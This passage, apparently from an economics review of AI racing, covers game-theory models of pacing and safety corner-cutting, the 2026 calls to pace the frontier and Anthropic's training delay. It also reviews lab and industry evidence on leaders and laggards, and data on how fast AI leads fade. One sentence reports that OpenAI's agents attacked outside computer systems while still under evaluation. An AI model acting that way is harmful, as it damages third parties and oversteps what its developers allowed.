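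A leader can safely test its rival's intentions only if it soon finds out what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh next assumed that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model, after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. If the rival then races too, it goes no faster than the first firm, which keeps its lead.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard above the safety level, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive.

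| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time, so at a hazard of 0.6, a secret head start of less than 0.05 is enough to tempt a firm to cheat. These units do not translate into months of AI progress, but the table shows that the need for openness depends strongly on the danger. When firms expect only moderate danger, they have to see each other's progress almost immediately to deter cheating.

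Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside each company and report on models before release. Their version with a lag assumes that a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. That is doubtful for AI, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems while the company was still evaluating them. Secret progress can therefore be dangerous in itself, in addition to tempting others to race.

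### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing new technology, not from owning it, so it ends when both firms have stopped. Safety does not improve in the meantime.

They found that when each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped, the frontier goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started. It also goes no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too.

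For example, suppose two firms share a fixed market, and a firm one step ahead sells about 2.7 times as much as its rival. Each step takes one unit of time, and the hazard rate of disaster rises by 0.1 with every step. A firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.6 steps, with a 12% chance of disaster by then. Two competing firms might continue for up to 5 steps, at which point the chance would be 71%. Their combined sales would be the same in both cases.

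If each firm is slow enough to learn that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If they learn faster, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they still push the frontier too far. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a reckless type that never stops.

Faster news can even do harm when trust is moderate, because a company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. In the September model, more openness only helps. The difference matters for policy, since a company that pauses a training run can resume it, while one that dismisses its researchers or gives up its chips may be unable to resume. A leader that can reverse its restraint runs much less risk of falling behind permanently.

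### Laggards that give up safety for speed

Firms in both models choose only how fast to go, but a laggard may also be able to go faster by skipping safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), they showed that developers skimp on safety under competitive pressure, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse.

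In a simple version, two developers each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that their AI causes no disaster if they win. Each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the laggard has nothing to lose and chooses zero safety. A leader that starts 0.3 ahead can then keep a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to about 40%. If the two start even, both choose zero safety.

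The laggard's recklessness is harmful here because it forces the leader to be reckless too. Making defeat less painful for the laggard would reduce that pressure. If losing safely were worth half as much to the laggard as winning safely, a leader 0.3 ahead could keep a safety level of 0.6, because the laggard would gain nothing by undercutting it.

A bigger lead makes the leader more careful in this example but less willing to slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the example, only winning matters, so the leader can give up any lead it doesn't need to win. In their model, the leader earns more the further it is ahead of its rival, so giving up any of its lead reduces its earnings. Which is closer to AI depends on whether companies are competing mainly for a single decisive breakthrough or for this year's customers.

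The two approaches also have different implications for openness. If developers choose their safety level only once, seeing a close rival just gives the leader a reason to cut more corners, but if they can keep adjusting it, seeing each other lets them respond to each other's restraint. AI companies do keep adjusting, which favours openness, though it might still backfire just before a decisive training run.

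*Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) describes a race over time in which a state that waits can learn more before it uses a risky technology. Waiting is harder for a laggard that expects its rival to win in the meantime. Experimenters can test whether people who fall behind make more unsafe choices.

### When a leader pauses and the laggard does not

Roussel and colleagues studied two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all economically useful work) or to pause and concentrate on safety. They assumed racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down but does not rule out winning. They found four possible situations, depending on the gap between the states and how bad a catastrophe would be.

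| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would cost far more than winning could bring |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a small chance to overtake |
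| Preemption | Both race | Fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe, typically when the states are nearly level |

Subversion most resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, because in both the leader holds back while the laggard races. But in the pacing plan the laggard also holds back once it has caught up, whereas in subversion it hopes to win. An observer watching two states could not tell whether they were following the pacing plan or engaged in subversion until the gap between them had closed.

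Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more likely because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. That fear is weak evidence of what governments will do. The analysis concerns how national leaders weigh catastrophe against defeat, which polls and open letters measure only indirectly.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A leader might also offer the laggard something in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up the most dangerous technology. Similarly, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build such weapons but only 9 have, though they acknowledge that alliances also contributed to this restraint.

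In the model, research produces useful discoveries at random, and one of these eventually is transformative AI, which ends the race. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, the race begins.

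Money would not work as well as shared knowledge. The leader would stop paying once its lead was secure, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

The size of the gap determines whether both sides accept a deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win without sharing anything. Both accept only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, because the leader will then make concessions to remove even a distant threat.

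Whether the gap must be in a middle range depends on how large the benefits of ordinary discoveries are. When the benefits are small, a laggard far enough behind stops racing even without a deal, as in the older models of the discouragement effect. When they are very large, both states race whatever the gap.

Spillovers could weaken this bargain in AI. A laggard that already learns much of what the leader knows from published papers and distillation has less reason to give anything up in exchange. The leader also has to find knowledge to share that is valuable but does not help the laggard build the forbidden technology. This may be harder in AI than in nuclear power, because the same methods often serve both purposes.

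### One company's restraint or a rule for all

With more than two competitors, a leader that slows down has to worry about all of them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put less of them into safety and more into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off on average.

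*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example of three equal companies racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, so the comparison shows how strong the incentive to race could be, not how dangerous AI is.

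Each company in this model gets the full benefit of a better chance at the commercial prize but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. If one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would earn anyway. Either way, one company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does.

Safety spending alone does not solve this. When Gan raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% at every company, they raced faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. He expects the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

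### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common limits among democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would directly address the problem of hidden models.

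*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. It also quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Amodei thus treats the lead as time to spare, as in the safety example above. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a leader whose rival never paces should slow down only if the danger is above the upper cutoff, however long its lead.

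Support for a common rule does not show that leaders are more willing than laggards to slow down, because a laggard gains if the leader has to wait, and a company can endorse a rule without slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal.

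The critics' charge that pacing would protect the leaders is stronger against some parts of the proposals than others. A ceiling on capability holds back only companies at the frontier and lets laggards catch up, as happens under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan. A limit on everyone's speed preserves the existing ranks. Expensive audits required of every developer would protect the leaders most, because high fixed costs drive weaker laggards out.

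Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it postponed the main training run for its next model from November until at least January and said it would move more than 100 technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". He called it that because leading American companies are usually only months apart, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

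The company also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise wholly inadequate.

Anthropic's delay is a real case of a company near the front slowing down, but it does not show that the company's rank was the reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a tension in being ahead, which gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic was also under growing criticism from safety researchers, and its shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, so the delay may have cost its owners little. Anthropic has said it will wait longer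 if the safety work is not ready in January. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint, especially if a rival had taken the lead by then.

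## Does falling behind raise or lower effort? Experiments and older industries

We can rarely tell how a company's rank affected a single decision, such as Anthropic's delay, because too much else changes at the same time. Experiments avoid much of this problem because the experimenter sets the prize, the costs and sometimes the starting positions, and records every player's choices. Studies of older industries look at real firms with far more money at stake, but researchers usually have to infer a firm's effort from the products it released.

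### Patent races in the laboratory

Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's prediction that, in a race partly decided by luck, leaders put in more effort than laggards and both put in more as the gap narrows.

The players mostly didn't behave this way. Leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted. A wider gap also did not leave the leader racing alone. Level players invested more near the finish, which fits the theory. But players in general invested more as they progressed, so this may have had little to do with their rivals.

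A result like this can mean that rank matters less than the theory implies, or that people cannot work out the best plan. Finding that plan requires reasoning backwards from the finish through every possible gap, which few players could do in their heads. The endless races that Breitmoser and colleagues ran suggest that mistakes are part of the explanation. Players responded less to rule changes than the standard theory predicts. Their choices fitted well with a version of the theory in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err, and expect others to err too. If leaders make mistakes, a laggard has more reason to stay in the race.

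In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) removed luck from the research itself. They paid 94 people in Montreal to play ten races each, against a new random opponent every time, for 470 races in total. A player needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20, and tied players shared it. In each round, a player could take no step, one step for 0.2 or two steps for 0.8. If both players took at least one step, each also received a free point, which represented what rival firms learn from each other.

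Some races began level, while in others one player started two or four points ahead, and the players took turns having the head start. This is a version of the race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, so in theory a player two points behind should quit immediately, and the leader should then take one cheap step at a time. Level players should each take two steps at a time.

On a scale from 0 to 2, effort averaged about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. The effort ranking supports both the view that rivals invest most when level and the discouragement effect, but laggards didn't give up as early as they should have.

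| Position | No step | One step | Two steps | Average effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% | 1.70 |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% | 1.40 |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% | 1.41 |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% | 1.15 |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% | 1.47 |
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% | 0.78 |

Laggards gave up gradually as the gap grew, and leaders relaxed once they were safe. A leader two points ahead worked only about a fifth harder than its laggard, but a leader four points ahead worked almost twice as hard. When the gap was five points or more, laggards invested nothing 94% of the time, and leaders usually took the single cheap step.

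The laggards who kept competing were probably wasting their money. A 5% chance of winning the prize of 20, for example, was worth 1, little more than the cost of a single round at full effort. Players seem to have learned this with experience. In the longer races, laggards averaged 1.10 if they played those races first, but only 0.59 if they had already played five shorter ones. Discouragement may therefore be weaker among competitors who are new to a race, and AI companies cannot practise theirs beforehand.

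The experiment gives stronger evidence about how a head start affects winning than about how falling behind affects effort. Kassab and Xie assigned the head starts, so a head start must have caused the extra wins. But they did not assign the positions that players reached later. A player who decides to sit out a race falls behind as a result, so comparing leaders with laggards overstates how much being behind reduces effort. The prize was also worth only five Canadian dollars, and each player could see exactly how far ahead or behind the other was.

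### Spillovers and tougher competition

Players in Montreal also invested more after a spillover. With the gap held constant, effort was 0.81 higher on the 0 to 2 scale when both players had received a free point in the previous round. The difference was about 1.0 for laggards, 0.5 for leaders and 0.3 for players who were level.

Kassab and Xie take this to mean that spillovers encourage investment, but the design cannot establish that. Players received the free point only if both had just invested, and someone who has just invested is likely to do so again with or without a free point. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to hand out free points at random. The spillover also helped both players equally, so it brought them closer to the finish without closing the gap between them. In AI, by contrast, a laggard usually has more to learn from the leader than vice versa.

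In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) had players compete in a step-by-step race like the one in Aghion's growth models. When competition became tougher, players who were level with their rival invested more and those who were behind invested less, as the theory predicts. Because the experimenters controlled the strength of competition, this is better evidence for the reasoning behind the inverted-U than industry averages are, though it doesn't show how large either effect would be in a real market.

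Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, let players choose between cooperating and competing. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started with a gap between them, but they tended to stop cooperating as the finish approached. If AI companies behave the same way, an agreement to slow down would be easiest to reach among level rivals and hardest to maintain when they think a decisive breakthrough is near.

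### Falling behind and cutting corners

A competitor that falls behind can also respond by taking more risk instead of spending more. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this online in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Each participant played a company developing a technology against one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid 1.4 more in that round.

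The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. The winner, or both players after a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

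These rules make a little unsafe development very tempting. In a nine-round race in the group with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, that player wins by half a step with only a 10% chance of a setback, and their expected earnings rise to about 99. But if both choose unsafe development every round, each can expect to earn only about 7.

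Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%. They chose it more often at 10%, but the researchers added that group after seeing how people had behaved in the first two.

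The result about falling behind is exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for it after their planned tests had failed. Such results are more likely to be flukes, because researchers can look for many different patterns. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also made more unsafe choices, but only under some conditions. The table uses the fullest regression to compare a player one step behind with a player who is level.

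| What happened in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice |
| --- | --- |
| Both chose safe | 34% higher |
| The player chose safe and the rival unsafe | 8% higher |
| The player chose unsafe and the rival safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose unsafe | 19% lower |

The 34% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). The other three figures come from adding up the regression's coefficients. They suggest that after choosing unsafe development themselves, players chose it less often when they were behind. When the researchers fitted a single effect of the gap for all four situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

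This is much weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, but the analysis could also hide a real effect. Unsafe development is faster, so people who like to take risks tend to get ahead. This would make leaders look reckless even if falling behind made everyone less careful. Giving some players a random head start, as in the Montreal experiment, would separate the effect of falling behind from the effect of players' willingness to take risks.

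The setback in this game also hurts only the player who took the risk. A company that skips safety work on powerful AI would endanger its rivals and the public too, so the experiment cannot show how a leader behaves when the danger is shared. It tests only whether a player who is behind and has little to lose will gamble.

### The same race with language models

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. The team also reran the regression on the human data and got almost exactly the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but adds no new evidence about people.

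The models differed far more from one another than from people as a group. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's Gemini models. The choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5 depended mainly on what the rival had just done, while those of GPT-5-nano depended most on the gap.

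In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, to 50% for those in last place and 63% for leaders. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because a model that often chooses unsafe development gets ahead by doing so. A slightly newer model, GPT-5.4-nano, responded to the description of the executive but hardly at all to its rank.

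Some models also probably failed to identify their rank. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better. Even so, these results are weak evidence of how companies respond to falling behind, and they make it risky to use language models in place of human players when studying AI races.

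### Rank in sport

Sport has real stakes and public scores. Weightlifters must also announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can observe how much risk they meant to take as well as whether they succeeded. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected, which looks more like an effect of pressure than of complacency.

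This resembles the idea that laggards gamble, but only for laggards who are close behind. A lifter far behind may be unable to lift enough to win, or may be protecting a respectable place, as an AI company with paying customers might.

The best-known claim that falling behind raises effort comes from basketball. In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2011) studied more than 18,000 professional games and found that teams one point behind at half-time won about six percentage points more often than expected. When the score is close, luck largely determines which team is ahead at half-time, so the comparison is fairer than most. Berger and Pope concluded that being slightly behind motivates people.

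In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023) repeated the analysis and found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby. In basketball, they found it in professional men's games from the years that Berger and Pope had used, but not in other years, in college games or in the women's league. When they combined all the data, they could not rule out an effect of zero, and any true effect was probably small.

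Sport is a better guide to motivation and risk than to investment. A team at half-time can change how hard it plays but not how many players it has on the court, whereas a company can change its budget. The larger body of evidence gives little reason to think that being narrowly behind increases motivation.

### Disk drives

Several studies have examined disk drive makers because trade reports tracked which firms sold which drives. Christensen also developed his account of complacent leaders by studying this industry.

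Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. He measured innovation by new product introductions, and the pattern held when he controlled for differences in technological opportunity, firms' difficulty in raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. He saw this as support for Reinganum's argument that the leader has less to gain.

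But new products measure firms' output rather than their spending. A laggard can often learn from a drive the leader already sells, which makes its next step cheaper. Suppose each step costs the leader 10 and the laggard 5. If the leader spends 100 and the laggard 60, the laggard takes 12 steps to the leader's 10 while spending 40% less.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, when established firms were slower than newcomers to adopt the smaller drive. He tried to separate three forces that could have affected the established firms' decisions. New drives would take sales from their old ones (the replacement effect), they had a reason to move early to keep newcomers out, and their costs of innovating might have been higher or lower than a newcomer's.

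Igami built a model of the firms' decisions, estimated the costs that would best explain them, and then calculated what the firms would have done without each influence on those decisions. The established firms had a strong reason to move early and a large cost advantage, but the fear of losing existing sales made them hesitate. That fear explained at least 57% of the innovation gap between them and newcomers.

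This is some of the best evidence that calculated complacency can be large. It also weakens the organisational explanation, because these firms would have been slow even if they had been well run. But the estimate assumes that firms looked ahead and chose the most profitable plan. If managers delayed for other reasons, the model might attribute some of that delay to lost sales. The estimate also compares established firms with newcomers rather than the technological leader with its laggards, a distinction that Rasmusen thought important.

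In the disk drive industry, whether leaders keep their position seems to depend on the age of the technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* examined the industry from 1977 to 1997. Small firms sold their own products when they pioneered a new generation of drives or improved a young one. In mature generations, small firms licensed their improvements to others, and the leaders tended to stay in front.

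Later data show the same pattern. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, compared how much firms increased the capacity of their largest drives each quarter between 2005 and 2010. In all seven market segments, firms that already had above-median capacity improved more. For desktop computers, they added an average of 124 gigabytes per quarter, against 99 for the others. For 2.5-inch laptop drives, the figures were 76 and 40.

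Some of this is arithmetic. If two firms each improve their best drive by 10%, the one starting at 1,000 gigabytes adds twice as much capacity as the one starting at 500. The quarterly figures also vary hugely around the averages. But the laggards' fate supports the idea that the leaders were becoming more dominant. The industry shrank from ten firms to three in about a decade, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had been behind in the technology.

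These departures may also make Lerner's result overstate how much effort laggards make in general. Once a laggard gives up, it soon leaves the industry and therefore the data, so the laggards that remain are the ones that still thought it worth competing.

### Large computers

Researchers often cite Khanna's (1995) *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* alongside Lerner's study. It examined the introduction of new mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used for their heaviest computing. Steinmetz cites Khanna, Lerner, and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004) as evidence that the firm behind tries to catch up. In Czarnitzki and Kraft's study, challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a position. Doraszelski more cautiously cites Khanna and Lerner as showing such behaviour "at least in some cases".

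Like Lerner, Khanna counted new products. *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) points out that such research did not examine whether a firm that innovates in one period is more likely to do so in the next. This matters because a laggard could introduce many products but always stay one generation behind and never threaten the leader.

Some studies examine the number of competitors rather than their rank. Wu describes research by Macieira (2009) on supercomputers, which found that both leaders and laggards innovated faster as the number of competitors rose, until a point after which more competitors slowed both down. If that holds for AI, a new company entering the race could affect everyone's investment without changing who is first or second.

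### Intel and AMD

For many years, Intel led the market for personal computer processors, and AMD was its only serious rival. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More*, estimated that processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, contrary to the idea that a laggard pushes the leader to innovate. They also estimated that consumers would still have been $12 billion a year worse off without AMD, because Intel would have charged more.

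The explanation is that processors last for years. People who already own a computer will buy another only if it is noticeably better, so even without a rival, Intel has to compete with the processors it sold a few years ago. A monopolist also keeps more of the profit from each improvement, because it does not have to cut prices to match a competitor's.

The study suggests that weakening AMD, the laggard, without removing it could have helped consumers, though it doesn't imply that AMD was useless. In another of Goettler and Gordon's calculations, shutting AMD out of half the market made consumers better off, because the benefits of faster innovation build up over time.

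Nobody observed Intel without AMD, so all these figures depend on the model's predictions of how the two firms would have behaved. The 4.2% difference is also small enough that modestly different assumptions might reverse it. The more useful finding is that a leader without a serious rival may have other reasons to keep innovating.

AI companies have less need than Intel to improve their products in order to sell replacements. Most of their customers pay by the month or by usage, so a company keeps earning from an old model. But better models attract customers who had no use for the earlier ones, which would give even an unchallenged AI leader some reason to improve.

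A market leader can be behind in one respect. In 2000, when the newcomer Transmeta introduced a processor that used much less power, Intel promised to match it the following year and announced technologies that would put Intel ahead a year or two later. Doraszelski cites this as an example of a laggard trying to catch up, although Intel was by far the larger firm. A company that leads one AI ranking and trails in another could likewise act as both leader and laggard.

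### Can the results be reconciled?

The size of the gap explains much of the disagreement among the experiments. In Zizzo's races, laggards who were moderately behind kept pace with their leaders. Laggards in Montreal worked fairly hard when they were two points behind but almost never did when they were five behind. Luck may explain why leaders outspent close laggards in Montreal but not in Zizzo's races. Zizzo's laggards could hope for a lucky step, but a laggard in Montreal gained ground only if the leader chose to do less. This would fit Konrad's comparison of contests with and without luck.

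Gap size alone does not explain why laggards in disk drives and mainframes seem to have innovated more than leaders, while laggards in the laboratory invested less. Spillovers could explain the difference if they made each step cheaper for the laggard, as in the example where a firm takes more steps with a smaller budget. None of these industry studies compares spending with progress in a way that would test this. The Montreal experiment cannot test it either, because its spillovers helped the leader as much as the laggard.

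The choice between effort and risk may account for some of the remaining difference. A firm that takes on risky projects will sometimes release a striking new product, and a count of innovations includes the successes but not the failures. *Penalizing Underdogs* offers indirect evidence that laggards depend on risky projects. It found that laws making it harder to dismiss staff reduced the number and influence of laggards' patents. The decline came mainly from radical innovations, which require a firm to reorganise its people and other resources. Laggards that cannot reorganise apparently do not compensate by doing more of their usual work.

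The same finding suggests why two competitors that are equally far behind might react differently. A start-up can abandon its plans in a week, but a large company with a product to maintain, or a government department with permanent staff, may be unable to change its plans quickly.

Even if all three explanations are right, two findings still conflict. Leaders in the Montreal experiment reduced their effort once the laggard was far behind, whereas Goettler and Gordon estimate that Intel would have worked slightly harder with no laggard. This is probably because the prize in the experiment was fixed, so a player who was sure to win gained nothing by finishing sooner, while Intel earned more from every improvement that customers would pay for. How hard an AI company works when it is far ahead should therefore depend on whether it sees the race as a contest for one prize or as a market that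 grows as its models improve.

The main lesson from the industry studies about laggards is that progress is not a reliable measure of effort. An AI company that releases models more often than the leader, or gains on it in tests, may be spending more, copying more cheaply, or benefiting from the one success among several risky projects. Only information about its budget and failed projects could show which explanation is right.

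## How quickly does a lead in AI disappear?

The faster a lead disappears, the less a company earns by taking it and the less a laggard has to spend to catch up. Laggards should then keep trying, which weakens the case for increasing dominance. But a leader whose advantage fades within months has to keep investing to hold its place. A long-lasting lead discourages laggards more, and it gives the leader time to invest less or, if it fears an accident, to slow development.

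Measurements of how long an AI lead lasts range from weeks to more than a year, mainly because customers leave a model much faster than its developer loses its position.

### How long a model keeps its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. Customers can switch models by changing one line of code. The data cover 358 models from February 2024 to October 2026. The main results concern frontier models, defined as those in the top tenth for capability when they went on sale.

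The typical frontier model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within about 20 weeks and 96% within a year, counting from a month after launch, when customers have had time to adopt it. Better models keep arriving, while the older model works as well as before and its price rarely changes. The leading models that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely faced a new rival of similar or greater capability more than once every two weeks.

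To find out who took the lost revenue share, they assumed that the appeal of models more than six months old with unchanged prices stays the same, so any fall in those models' share shows how much the alternatives have improved. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of what a frontier model lost. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with the same developer. The four-fifths estimate comes from only 28 models, and it drops to just over half if the comparison uses models at least a year old.

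Frontier models lose half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, but show no measurable loss in translation. Programming customers respond most strongly to capability, so they adopt a new leader quickly and leave it just as quickly.

Market share can fall without income falling. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so a model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than it had near launch. This growth also helps laggards, because they can lose share and still earn as much as before.

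OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers, who can switch models easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly do not buy through it. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly because they have to test each new model in their own systems. Chatbot users may leave an old model even faster, but usually because the chatbot's developer has moved them to its own newer model, so it keeps them as customers. A lead therefore probably protects a company's total revenue for longer than twelve weeks.

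### How long a developer stays ahead

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of customer spending on the OpenRouter marketplace. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor. Anthropic remained in front, with the highest revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks for which Zhang and colleagues compared developers.

They also measured how long a developer's advantage in capability lasts. They combined many test results into one scale and found 47 occasions when a release sharply improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The typical gain was 0.51 standard deviations, or about six months of progress at the pace of the frontier. It shrank to 0.33 after six months and to 0.20, or a little over two months of progress, after a year.

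The estimated overall rate at which a lead fades is 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. An advantage that fades at *d* log points a year is multiplied by *e*^(−*d*) each year, so its half-life is 0.693/*d* years, or about 12 months at 0.7 and 17 months at 0.5. A single model's revenue share fades at about 3.2 log points a year, a half-life of about 11 weeks.

The estimate for developers is very uncertain. One version has a 90% interval of 0.17 to 1.42 log points, or a half-life of six months to four years, and another is consistent with the advantage not fading at all. The measure also counts large improvements in position that did not put a developer in first place, so it does not show how long companies stay in first place.

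Still, the difference between a model and its developer matters for investment. Suppose taking the lead initially raises a company's profit by 6 a year. If that advantage fades at 3.2 log points a year, it is worth 6/3.2, or about 1.9, in total. If it fades at 0.5 to 0.7, it is worth between 8.6 and 12. A company that can carry its data, methods and experience into its next model therefore has about five times the incentive to take the lead as one that has to start again each time.

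But the company has to keep releasing models to benefit. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a developer with 27% of the market would lose half its share in about four months if it stopped improving its models. This makes it hard for an AI leader to rely for long on the knowledge it already has, as leaders sometimes do in Doraszelski's model. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that at least three quarters of what developers spend on new models replaces capability that rivals have made obsolete, so a leader can spend heavily without pulling away.

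### Why a developer may not want to keep pace

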